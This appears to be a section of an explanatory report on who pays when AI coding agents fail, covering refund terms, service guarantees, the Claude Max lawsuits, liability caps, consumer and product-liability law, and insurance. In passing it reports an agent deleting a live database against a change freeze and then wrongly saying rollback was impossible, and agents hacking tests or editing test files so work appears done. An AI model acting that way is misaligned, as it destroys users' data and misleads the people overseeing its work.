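- In *Agent 4 fixes have chewed up all my credits TO DO NOTHING!*, a customer reported paying for tasks that the agent had worked on but never added to the program. The customer discovered this on asking for the same simple change a third time, and then ran out of credits.

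If these accounts are accurate, the white screen was clearly poor work, and the customer paid for the correction loop that followed. The missing changes are harder to classify. If they never reached the program, the customer could argue that no checkpoint, as Replit defines it, had occurred, and that Replit owed a refund for a billing error. If the agent had frozen, as another forum user suspected, the $16.93 edit could also have resulted from a fault in Replit's software. The customer would need Replit's records to prove either point.

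### What refunds for failed runs would change

Refunding every failed run would not necessarily save buyers money. In the earlier example, a successful run costs $1 and a failed one $2, so an agent that succeeds 80% of the time costs $1.50 per completed task. If the seller refunded the failed runs, it would have to charge $1.50 for each successful one to earn the same revenue. The buyer's average cost would stay the same, but an unusually high number of failures would no longer raise the bill.

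The seller's incentive would change more. Suppose computing costs the seller 60% of the original prices, or $0.60 for a successful run and $1.20 for a failed one. The table shows the seller's profit per completed task.

| Success rate | Failed runs charged | Failed runs refunded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | $0.60 | $0.60 |
| 90% | $0.49 | $0.77 |

If buyers purchase the same number of tasks, a more reliable agent lowers profit for a seller that charges for failures and raises it for one that refunds them. A full refund in effect turns usage-based pricing into outcome-based pricing and shares its weakness, because the seller keeps its fee for a hack that nobody notices.

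Refunds can also make buyers careless or dishonest. A customer could send the agent tasks that are probably impossible, knowing that failures will be refunded, or report working code as a failure and keep it. A seller might limit this by refunding only half the price of a failed run, or by capping each customer's refunds.

### Terms at Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor

Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms are about as strict as Replit's. Anthropic's *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* makes subscription payments non-refundable except in cases of fraud or where its terms or the law provide otherwise. Anthropic sometimes returns unused credits, for example when a customer moves to a team plan, but it never refunds used ones, even those spent on failed runs.

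Customers in the UK and the European Economic Area may get a refund within 14 days of purchase, reduced according to how much they have used, so a subscriber who spends most of their allowance on failed runs in the first week would get little back.

OpenAI's terms make all sales final and its prepaid credits non-refundable unless the law requires a refund. OpenAI's *Unauthorized ChatGPT or API Credit Purchase Charges* describes a separate process for charges the customer never approved. The terms also make customers "solely responsible" for checking that OpenAI deducts the right number of credits, which is hard when the deduction includes hidden reasoning that they can't count. OpenAI went beyond these terms when it restored customers' balances after deducting some charges twice.

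Disputing a charge through a bank instead also has risks. Replit warns that a chargeback, in which the bank reverses a disputed payment, can lock the customer's account. Anthropic's support team can't process a refund while a bank dispute is open.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gave refunds in 2025 after it replaced a fixed allowance of requests with a smaller set of credits that customers spent at token rates. AiNews' *Cursor Faces Backlash Over Pro Plan Changes and Surprise Usage Charges* reported that one team used up a $7,000 annual subscription in a day. LeadDev quoted a user whose costs had risen from about $100 a month to between $20 and $30 a day with no change in how they worked. Cursor admitted that it had explained the change badly and offered refunds for unexpected charges between 16 June and 4 July. It kept usage-based pricing for the most advanced models.

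Cursor gave refunds because it had notified customers poorly, so a customer could qualify even if the agent's work was excellent. Replit and Cursor both paid when many customers complained at once about charges from a known period. A customer with one bad run can't make the same case, because they have no group of similar complaints or known period to point to.

### Failed requests and failed tasks

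Some sellers don't charge for failed requests, but an agent can fail at its task even when the model answers every request. It might, for example, leave a shop's tax function broken.

According to Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?*, customers of its API, the interface through which other companies' software calls its models, pay only for "successful API calls and completed tasks". Anthropic uses "successful" in a technical sense, not as a promise about the work. *Stop reasons and fallback* includes refusals and answers cut off at a length limit among the ways a successful response can end.

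| How the request ends | Does the customer pay? |
| --- | --- |
| The request fails | No |
| The customer's software disconnects while the request is on track to succeed | Yes |
| The answer reaches the length limit and stops | Yes |
| The model refuses partway through | Yes, for the output before the refusal |
| The model gives a wrong answer | Yes |

Anthropic's *Streaming refusals*, as it stood in May 2026, describes the charge for refusals. The text written before a refusal costs little. At the Claude Opus 5.5 rates used earlier, 500 tokens of output cost one cent. Retrying with another model can cost far more, because that model has to process and store the whole conversation again. Storage alone would cost $1.00 for a 200,000-token conversation.

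AWS, Amazon's cloud service, describes a credit that removes most of this second cost. When Claude Fable 5 refuses a request, the refusal can include a code. If the customer's software promptly sends that code and the same conversation to Claude Opus 4.8, the customer doesn't pay again to store the part already stored for the first model. This is one of the few repayments linked to a model's behavior, but it covers only the extra cost of the retry, not the refused request or earlier steps.

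The cost of earlier steps matters more in a long run. If a 100-step run fails at its last request and the harness can't resume it, Anthropic doesn't charge for that request, but the buyer still owes nearly all of the $3.98 that the whole run would have cost.

A buyer who gets a model through another company also depends on that company's rules. In *High Server Traffic (credits gone)*, a user on Google's developer forum reported losing credits when a server error interrupted requests to Claude Opus. If the report is accurate, the user paid for failed requests. Anthropic says it doesn't charge for such failures when customers use its API directly.

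### What an SLA measures

An SLA for an online service usually promises availability, which is the share of time the service is working:

Availability = minutes the service was working / total minutes in the period

A 30-day month has 43,200 minutes, so 99.9% availability allows 43.2 minutes of downtime. The contract also sets the credits for missing the threshold. For example, a buyer with a $10,000 monthly bill might get 10% off if availability falls below 99.9% and 25% off if it falls below 99%. These terms are invented, but cloud services often use similar tiers.

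| What happens during the month | Availability | Service credit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The service is down for 40 minutes | 99.91% | $0 |
| The service is down for 3 hours | 99.58% | $1,000 |
| The service is down for 8 hours | 98.89% | $2,500 |
| The service is never down, but the agent fails a fifth of its tasks | 100% | $0 |

If failed runs cost twice as much as successful ones, the buyer in the last row spends a third of its bill, or $3,333, on failures. The seller has met its promise, so it owes nothing. The buyer whose service was down for three hours probably used about $42 less than usual and gets a $1,000 credit. That credit may be fair, because an outage can stop a company's staff from working, but it is unrelated to what the buyer spends on failed runs.

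Some SLAs count failed requests instead of minutes of downtime, but even a low failure rate can break many long runs. If each request has a 99.9% chance of succeeding, nearly one in ten runs of 100 requests will hit at least one error (1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%). A harness that retries failed requests can save most of those runs when errors are isolated, but it can do little during an outage, when the retries fail too.

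How an SLA measures service can also favor the seller. An SLA that used Anthropic's definition of a successful response would count refusals as successes. Two hours of downtime count the same at 3 a.m. on a Sunday as on the afternoon when the shop needs its agent most. Buyers should check whether the seller applies credits automatically, since a buyer who has to claim them may miss the deadline.

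Sellers have good reason to guarantee availability first, because server records and the buyer's own software can both show whether a request got a response. Nobody has to judge the quality of an answer, and the buyer can't cause a breach by describing a task badly.

### What a guarantee of finished work would need

The refund terms of Replit, Anthropic and OpenAI contain no promise that an agent will finish its tasks or that its work will be accurate. A seller could make such a promise in the same form as an availability guarantee, for example by giving a buyer a credit for any month in which the agent completes fewer than 80% of the buyer's tasks.

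Chance has a large effect on success rates measured over small numbers of tasks. If an agent's true success rate is exactly 80% and the buyer gives it 100 tasks a month, it will complete fewer than 80 of them in about 44% of months. A seller that promised 80% would owe a credit in those months, even though the agent's true rate was as promised. A fairer contract would set the trigger for credits below 80%. The table shows triggers that would wrongly penalize an 80% agent about 3% of the time, and how often they would detect an agent whose true rate had fallen to 70%.

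| Tasks per month | Credit due if the agent completes fewer than | Chance of a credit at a true rate of 80% | Chance of a credit at a true rate of 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 13 | 3% | 23% |
| 100 | 73 | 3% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 777 | 3% | Over 99% |

The guarantee would work well for a large company, but a developer with 20 tasks a month would usually get nothing even after a serious decline. Small buyers could pool their results or count over a year instead of a month, but a yearly count would hide a bad few weeks such as Claude Code's in spring 2026. A running score like the one Velasevic and colleagues propose for testing promised quality would avoid fixed periods, though it would also need many tasks to detect a small decline.

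The contract must also define a completed task. Relying on the buyer's acceptance or on automated tests has the same weaknesses as under a fee for each accepted change. With tests, for example, an agent that finished 80 of 100 tasks and hacked 5 more would meet a guarantee of 85%. Two other definitions avoid these problems but have their own:

- **The agent passes a public benchmark.** Anyone can repeat the measurement, but the tasks are not the buyer's, and the seller can tune the agent to them.
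- **An outside reviewer checks a sample.** This is the hardest to manipulate. At $20 per review, 100 reviews a month would cost $2,000, which makes sense only for a large account.

The success rate also depends on the mix of tasks. If an agent completes 90% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, a buyer who sends three easy tasks for every hard one will see an 80% success rate. If the buyer then starts sending equal numbers of each, the rate falls to 70%, although the agent is just as good as before. The parties could avoid this by choosing a fixed set of tasks in advance and rerunning it every month. The set would have to stay hidden from the seller, which could otherwise train the agent on the answers.

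A guarantee about conduct might be easier to enforce than one about results. A seller could promise to refund any run in which the agent edits a test file without permission, makes the same failed edit more than five times or changes files outside a named folder. The buyer and seller could settle most disputes by checking the run's records, and the buyer wouldn't need hundreds of tasks to show a breach. The guarantee wouldn't cover honest mistakes or any hack its rules don't describe, but it would make the seller pay for some of the worst behavior. It would also suit an application vendor, which controls the harness and can block many of these actions before they happen.

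Any of these guarantees would be worth little if the only remedy were a credit for tokens. A full refund of a $4 run would barely help a buyer who lost $600 to an unnoticed hack. Credits would have to be large enough to affect how sellers train or configure their agents, and sellers would charge more for taking on that risk.

### The Claude Max lawsuits

Several recent disputes concern how much use a subscription includes rather than how well the agent works. The best documented is *Kahn v. Anthropic*, a proposed class action (a lawsuit that a few customers bring on behalf of many others with the same complaint).

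Anthropic sold two Claude Max plans, at $100 and $200 a month, as offering "5x or 20x more usage" than its Pro plan, which cost $17 to $20. *Anthropic Claude Max Usage Class Action Lawsuit 2026* (Levine, 2026) describes the complaint that Karl Kahn, a subscriber in Washington, D.C., filed on 14 June. The complaint relies on emails Anthropic sent in July 2025, when it introduced weekly limits. Anthropic told Pro subscribers to expect 40 to 80 hours a week with its model Sonnet 4. It told Max 5x subscribers to expect 140 to 280 hours, 3.5 times the Pro figure, and Max 20x subscribers to expect 240 to 480 hours, 6 times the Pro figure. Subscribers received figures only for their own plan, so they couldn't easily compare plans.

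The gap arises because Anthropic multiplied the five-hour session limit by 5 or 20 but raised the weekly limit by less. Suppose Pro allows 10 units of use per session and 200 per week. In this table, only the ratios between the plans come from the case.

| Plan | Units per session | Units per week | Full sessions per week | Monthly price per 100 weekly units |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pro ($20) | 10 | 200 | 20 | $10.00 |
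| Max 5x ($100) | 50 | 700 | 14 | $14.29 |
| Max 20x ($200) | 200 | 1,200 | 6 | $16.67 |

Someone who uses the whole weekly allowance pays more per unit on the more expensive plans. Under the plain reading of the advertisement, Max 20x would have cost half as much per unit as Pro. The larger plans still help people who need a lot of use in one sitting. Kahn reported that a single full session on Max 20x could consume 15% of the weekly allowance, so the allowance would cover fewer than seven such sessions.

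Anthropic asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that customers should understand the multiples as applying to each session. Law360 summarized its position in the headline *Anthropic Says It 'Never Promised' Fixed Claude Usage Rates*. Anthropic also pointed to a help page that explained the limits.

On 6 November, Magistrate Judge Alex Tse allowed the main part of the case to continue. He reasoned in his *ORDER on Motion to Dismiss* (2026) that customers pay by the month, so they could reasonably expect 5 or 20 times as much use per month. He called the advertising "plausibly misleading". *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the session limits were explained two links away from the main sales pages.

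The claims for breach of contract and negligent misrepresentation survived, as did a second plaintiff, Solomon Smith's, claim under a state consumer law. Tse dismissed Kahn's claim under the same law because Kahn had not shown that he used the plan for personal rather than commercial purposes. He also dismissed claims under two other California laws and rejected the argument that Anthropic acted unfairly by tightening limits during a billing period. The plaintiffs may amend the dismissed claims.

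At this stage a judge has to treat the plaintiffs' factual claims as true, so the ruling doesn't establish that Anthropic misled anyone. Tate (2026), in *Anthropic users are taking the company to court over Max subscription terms*, reported another class action over the same plans in September. Anthropic renamed the Max plans shortly before the November ruling.

The subscribers are asking for the value of the usage they didn't receive, so even if they won on every point, they would not gain a right to working code. A subscriber whose agent spent a whole week's allowance on a failed repair has the same claim as one whose agent did everything correctly. With a smaller allowance, though, each failed run uses up a larger share.

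### Google's quotas

Google's subscribers have made similar complaints. TechRadar's *‘It is unacceptable’* reported on 4 December that users of the AI Ultra plans had seen their quotas fall by 40% after a reset on 1 December. At the same price, a 40% cut raises the cost per unit of use by two thirds. The article draws partly on a Reddit thread by users of Antigravity, Google's coding agent, so the size of the drop may vary between users.

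TechRadar gives several causes. Google had removed the five-hour limits that kept users from using up a week's allowance in one sitting, and it had withdrawn some of the more efficient models. Background safety checks also counted toward the quota. These checks may well prevent harmful actions, but counting them toward the quota makes customers pay for the seller's supervision of its own agent.

A software fault can also use up a quota too quickly. In a GitHub bug report, a user named mascarenhas wrote that custom agents in one version of Antigravity's command-line tool used four times as much quota per token as in the previous version. If this one user's account is right, the same work would exhaust the allowance four times as fast, and a correct token count would not reveal the problem. The user found it by comparing the quota consumed with the tokens used, which is possible only when the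 seller shows both.

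## Legal liability and insurance

A refund returns at most what the buyer paid for a run, but a bad run can cost the buyer far more. Besides the wasted charges, the buyer may have to pay to repair the agent's work and may suffer wider damage, such as deleted data or lost sales. Contracts and laws treat these three kinds of loss differently.

### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building as an experiment. *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that the agent wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and told the agent not to proceed without his approval. Afterward, the agent told him that a rollback to an earlier state of the project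 would not work.

The agent was wrong. Replit's documentation, which The Stack quoted, said that a rollback covered database changes. Nolan writes that Lemkin recovered the data himself, while a Fast Company article quoted in *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos* credits Replit. If Lemkin had believed the agent and rebuilt the records by hand, its false answer would have made a recoverable loss expensive.

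Lemkin, who was billed by usage, wrote that he had run up $607.70 in charges beyond his $25 monthly plan in the first three and a half days. NDTV reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and promised to refund Lemkin "for the trouble". Masad gave no amount in his post, so it is unclear whether the refund covered only the charges or also Lemkin's time spent on repairs. The wider damage was probably small because the data survived. Replit also began separating test databases from live ones automatically and started work on a mode that lets the agent plan but not change anything.

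The refund was voluntary. If the data had been lost for good, Lemkin would have had to rely on his contract. Replit's commercial agreement, published seven months later, shows how the company would treat a similar loss now (Replit, 2026).

| Loss | Treatment under Replit's 2026 commercial agreement |
| --- | --- |
| Wasted charges | Fees are non-refundable |
| Repairing the work | The customer can claim direct damages, up to the fees it paid in the previous 12 months, if it proves a breach |
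| Wider damage | Replit does not pay for lost profits, interruption of business or other indirect losses |

Proving a breach could be hard because Replit promises only that its platform will work materially as its documentation describes. In Lemkin's case, the rollback feature apparently did work that way. The freeze seems to have been an instruction to the agent rather than a product feature, since Masad announced the planning mode in response to the incident. A customer could argue that an agent that ignores a plain order doesn't match its documentation, but the agreement contains no promise that the agent will follow instructions.

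Replit's *Shared responsibility model* makes the customer responsible for reviewing sensitive actions that the agent proposes. This division is reasonable when the agent asks before acting, but Lemkin's agent acted without asking.

People who use Replit for non-commercial purposes may have even less protection. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, quotes a 2026 version of Replit's consumer terms that excludes direct damages too, as far as the law allows (*Limitation on all categories of damages*).

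### Disclaimers, caps and indemnities

Sellers limit their liability with three kinds of contract term. A disclaimer removes promises about the product, a liability cap limits what a party pays for breaking the promises that remain, and an indemnity makes one party pay for claims that outsiders bring against the other. The table compares Replit's agreement with Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* and OpenAI's May 2025 services agreement.

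| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI | Replit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Promise about the service | None; "as is" | It will match its documentation | It will match its documentation |
| Promise that the output is accurate | None | None | None |
| Liability cap | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Main exceptions to the cap | Indemnities | Indemnities, gross negligence and willful misconduct | None listed |
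| Claims by outsiders that the seller covers | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

ConductAtlas found the same exceptions to the cap in a version of OpenAI's terms dated 1 January 2026. Under them, a customer that proves gross negligence (an extreme lack of care) can recover more than a year's fees. Anthropic's terms have no such exception, and they exclude liability for lost data, among other losses.

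Anthropic also makes customers responsible for deciding whether a person should review the output before they use it. Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover its coding agent, are nearly identical on this point. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) go further for agents, making the user responsible for whatever an agent does on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising it in proportion to the possible consequences.

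The indemnities cover a narrow risk. The seller may have to defend the online shop if the agent's code copies someone else's program and the program's owner sues, but not if the code overcharges customers for tax and they sue. Replit's customers must even defend Replit against claims that their use of the platform harmed someone else. OpenAI similarly requires a company that builds a product on its models to cover claims against OpenAI related to that product. These terms shift responsibility for harm from the model developer to the application vendor and then to the buyer, in the opposite direction to payments for tokens.

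Banks that offer AI agents can leave clients to bear the losses those agents cause. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan does this with its AI agent.

### A cap of twelve months' fees

Suppose the shop paid an application vendor $6,000 over the past year under terms like Replit's. The vendor's agent then deletes the shop's live orders, and the shop has no usable backup.

| Loss | Amount | Most the shop could claim before the cap |
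| --- | --- | --- |
| Wasted charges | $100 | $100 |
| Restoring the data and correcting the program | $14,900 | $14,900 |
| Profit lost while the shop is offline | $60,000 | $0 |
| Compensation to the shop's customers | $25,000 | Probably $0 |
| Total | $100,000 | $15,000 |

The cap reduces the $15,000 to $6,000, so the shop bears at least $94,000 even if it wins. Each side in an American lawsuit usually pays its own lawyers, so suing for $6,000 may not be worthwhile.

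A larger buyer might negotiate a cap of three times its annual fees, or $18,000. That would cover all $15,000 of the losses that the contract doesn't exclude, but none of the $85,000 that it does. In this example, the exclusions cost the shop far more than the cap does, so a buyer with bargaining power should try to change them first.

The vendor faces a different problem when it tries to recover its $6,000 from the model developer, because it may be unable to show a breach if the developer never promised accurate output. If the vendor has 10,000 customers like the shop and spends 40% of its revenue on the developer's model, it pays the developer $24 million a year, so a cap of twelve months' fees would easily cover the claim.

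If a faulty model update caused the same loss at all 10,000 customers, the vendor could owe $60 million, a full year's revenue. A successful claim against the developer would recover at most $24 million.

### Consumer law in the EU and the UK

Consumer law can override some of these terms, but only when the buyer is a person acting mainly for private purposes. EU Directive 2019/770 requires digital content and services to match the contract, be fit for the purposes such products normally serve, and have the qualities a consumer can reasonably expect. If they don't, the consumer can have the seller fix them free of charge. If that fails, the consumer can pay a lower price or, unless the fault is minor, end the contract.

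A general "as is" clause doesn't remove these rights. The seller has to point out specifically how its product falls short of the normal standard, and the consumer has to accept that shortfall expressly and separately. For a service supplied continuously, the seller also has to prove that the service matched the contract while the consumer was using it, and the consumer doesn't have to explain how the agent failed.

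It is less clear that one failed run breaches the directive. If comparable agents fail a fifth of their tasks, a consumer can't reasonably expect one that never fails. The consumer would have a stronger case if the seller had advertised a success rate the agent never reached, or if the agent repeatedly charged for changes it didn't make. Under the directive, each country's own law governs compensation for wider damage.

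The UK's Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to be of satisfactory quality, fit for its purpose and as described. If it isn't, the consumer is entitled to repair or replacement, then a price reduction of up to the full price. Section 46 covers a situation close to Lemkin's. If digital content damages a consumer's device or other digital content, and reasonable care and skill would have prevented this, the seller must repair the damage or pay compensation. A term that limits this right has to pass the Act's fairness test.

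An agent that runs on the seller's servers may count as a service instead. The Act then requires the seller to use reasonable care and skill, and the consumer can ask the seller to redo the work or lower the price. A court would have to decide whether a seller can take reasonable care and still supply an agent that sometimes deletes files. Neither law would help the online shop, because it is a business.

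### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence. Member states must apply it from 9 December 2026. As corrected by the *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems that customers use over the internet. It also treats AI providers as manufacturers. But it protects only natural persons, not companies, and covers a short list of losses.

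| Loss caused by a defective agent | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| Wasted token charges | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| The cost of correcting faulty code | Not by itself, for the same reason |
| Deleted family photos | Yes, unless the owner can restore them at no cost |
| A company's deleted customer database | No |
| A freelancer's deleted files, used for both work and private life | No |
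| Damage to that freelancer's laptop, also used for both | Yes |
| Physical injury | Yes |

The directive treats the freelancer's files and laptop differently because it excludes any data used even partly for professional purposes, but excludes other property only if it is used exclusively for those purposes. The stated reason for the stricter rule on data is to avoid an excessive number of lawsuits.

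The directive also defines a defect as a lack of the safety people are entitled to expect, so an agent that writes useless but harmless code isn't defective. According to ActuIA, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people but not for lost money. The directive changes nothing for most buyers whose runs fail, and it wouldn't cover Lemkin's business records either.

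Where the directive does apply, sellers can't exclude or cap their liability by contract. If a defective model makes an application vendor's product unsafe, the injured person can claim the full loss from either the vendor or the model's developer. The two companies can then settle between themselves who pays. A company that uses a small software maker's component may agree not to seek repayment from that maker, but this doesn't affect the injured person's rights.

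Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, when technical complexity makes this excessively difficult to prove. These rules could help someone whose only evidence is in the seller's logs. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland and Sweden proposed wording that may make the presumption easier to obtain.

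Member states have been slow to pass the necessary laws. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith counted three countries that had finished, twelve with drafts, seven at an early stage and five with no known progress. Products already on sale remain under the old rules, which date from 1985 and left unclear whether software was a product. A substantial modification can bring an older product under the new directive, so companies may argue over whether a new model turns an existing agent into a new product.

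### Contract and negligence law in the United States

A US business usually has to start from its contract. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, adds an implied promise that goods are fit for ordinary use. It is unclear whether software on a seller's servers counts as goods. A seller can also disclaim the promise if the wording is conspicuous, which helps explain why Anthropic and OpenAI print their disclaimers in capitals.

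Courts don't enforce every limit on liability. California law governs Replit's commercial agreement and Anthropic's agreement with customers outside the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract can cap damages for an ordinary breach but not for willful injury. In *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), the same court held that releases from liability for future gross negligence are generally unenforceable.

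A buyer would do better to show that the company behind an agent knew about a danger and did almost nothing than to argue that it intended harm, because an agent's action doesn't prove the company's intent even when it looks deliberate. After Masad said publicly that deleting a live database "should never be possible", a vendor that let its agent delete one without any safeguard would find it harder to argue that nobody could have foreseen the loss.

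Negligence requires a duty of care, a failure to meet it, and damage that the failure caused. The main obstacle for buyers is the economic loss rule, which generally prevents a party to a contract from suing in negligence for purely financial losses arising from the contract. In *Sheen v. Wells Fargo Bank* (2022), the California Supreme Court applied this rule to a borrower's claim that his bank had mishandled his requests to modify a loan. Wasted tokens and faulty code look like the same kind of loss. Deleted data is harder to classify, because a court could treat it as damaged property or as a financial loss.

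Under AB 316, a California law in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still argue that it took reasonable care, that the harm was unforeseeable or that the buyer was partly at fault.

### Court decisions about businesses' AI systems

The best-known decision on a company's responsibility for its AI is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot wrongly told him he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, found the airline negligent and awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages,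 plus interest and fees.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot's statement, not an agent's action. But the online shop is in the same position as Air Canada, so by the same reasoning it would probably have to compensate customers for its agent's mistakes. *Moffatt* gives the shop no right to recover that money from the seller.

Two later US rulings allowed claims against the companies that supplied the software. In *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), a federal court in California let a job applicant's discrimination claims continue against Workday, whose software screened candidates for employers. The court accepted that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts for another. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot after a teenager's death. The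 court treated the app as a product where the claims concerned flaws in its design.

Both were early rulings that decided only whether the claims could go ahead. They involved discrimination and a death, not a business that lost money on a failed run. Anthropic and OpenAI send most contract disputes to private arbitration, so public rulings on such losses may remain rare. Replit's commercial customers can go to court in San Francisco.

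### Insurance and guarantees

A buyer can insure against some of the losses it bears under its contracts, but ordinary business policies may not cover an agent's mistakes. Cyber insurance often pays only after an attack or a security failure, and professional liability insurance usually covers claims by clients, not the policyholder's own repair costs.

Some insurers have also started to exclude AI-related claims. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies in January 2026. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policies. It removes cover for claims based on any actual or alleged use of AI. A company whose policy includes this broader exclusion could lose cover for a bad decision only because an agent helped make it.

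Insurers worry most about receiving many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times in November 2025 that the industry could afford a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses caused by one AI provider's mistake. The faulty model update in the earlier example would be such a mistake. An insurer can't spread that risk by covering more customers if they all depend on the same model.

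Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI failures:

- **Munich Re** has offered aiSure since 2018. An AI seller guarantees a measurable level of performance to its customers, and the insurer covers what the seller owes if the system falls short. The seller pays the premium.
- **Armilla**, a Canadian company, launched a policy with insurers at Lloyd's of London in 2025. It covers claims against a company whose AI tool underperforms. The Financial Times gave the example of a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85%.
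- **AIUC**, an American startup that also launched in 2025, combines insurance for agents with a standard called AIUC-1, against which auditors test them.

Insurance that pays only when an agent's performance declines excludes much of the misbehavior described so far. An agent that has cheated on 4% of its tasks since the buyer adopted it hasn't declined. One bad run doesn't prove a decline either, for the same statistical reasons that make it hard to write guarantees of finished work for small buyers.

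Deductibles, the part of each loss that the policyholder pays, also leave most ordinary failures uncovered. Suppose the shop has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100,000 to its agent. A policy with a $10,000 deductible would pay out $90 a year on average. If the insurer spends 60% of its premiums on claims, it has to charge a premium of $150 a year. The policy protects the shop from a ruinous loss, but not from wasted tokens or a $5,000 repair.

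If the vendor buys the policy instead, it will probably raise its prices to recover the premium. Insurance can also make the vendor less careful, since the insurer pays for its mistakes. The insurer can counter this by testing agents before covering them, charging more for risky ones, and refusing to cover any that can reach a live database without approval. Reed Smith advises companies to compare their product liability, cyber and professional policies with the EU's new rules, paying particular attention to exclusions.

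### Who could prevent the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that the law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. That party then has a reason to prevent the accident whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

A cap weakens this incentive. The shop has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of losing $100,000, which is an expected loss of $100 a year. Suppose the vendor could cut that risk by 90% by keeping agents away from live databases, at a cost of $20 per customer.

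| | No safeguard | With the safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the safeguard | $0 | $20 |
| Expected loss to everyone | $100 | $10 |
| Total cost | $100 | $30 |
| Vendor's cost if its liability is capped at $6,000 | $6.00 | $20.60 |
| Vendor's cost if it is fully liable | $100 | $30 |

The safeguard saves $70 overall, and a fully liable vendor gains that $70 by adding it. A vendor with capped liability loses $14.60 per customer by adding it, unless customers notice and reward the improvement.

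The cheapest way to prevent a loss depends on its cause. The vendor controls the harness, the model developer controls the training, and the buyer knows which data it most needs to protect and can keep its own backup. A rule that always put the loss on the same company would often give the incentive to prevent it to a company that isn't best placed to do so.

Several legislators want developers and vendors to bear more of the loss. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products under US federal law and let people sue developers for harm. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* describes a bipartisan push to make the makers and users of advanced models civilly and criminally liable. The senators argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent cyberattacks by rogue agents.

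In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier to prove, in fault-based claims, that a company's failure caused an AI system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among the companies behind one system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the parties that usually support Commission President Ursula von der Leyen are split over whether to bring such rules back.

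*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Gabriel Weil, 2024) proposes strict liability for some harms from advanced AI, and punitive damages for near misses that reveal a risk too large for anyone to insure. This and the American proposals focus on serious harm to people outside the contract, so they would do little to help a buyer recover its token charges.

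Full liability also has drawbacks. If the vendor pays for every lost database, buyers have less reason to keep backups, although a court can reduce compensation for a careless buyer. Courts may also struggle to identify who could have prevented the loss most cheaply when a model, a harness and a vague instruction all contributed, and the inquiry could easily cost more than a $15,000 repair. A small vendor that owed $100,000 to each of several hundred customers would go bankrupt, so liability beyond what it could pay would neither compensate them nor give it much more incentive to prevent losses. Requiring vendors to carry insurance could help, but only if insurers are willing to sell it.

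A single rule for everyone would also make some buyers pay for protection they don't need. In the example, moving from capped to full liability raises the vendor's cost from $6 to $30 per customer. The shop would gladly pay another $24 a year to avoid an expected loss of $94, but a hobbyist whose worst possible loss is $500 has an expected loss of 50 cents.

The vendor could sell both versions, charging extra for full liability. The buyers who chose it would probably be mostly those with the most to lose, so the fee would have to rise with the value of what the agent can access. If a vendor refused to offer full liability at any reasonable price, buyers would have reason to doubt how far it trusts its own agent.
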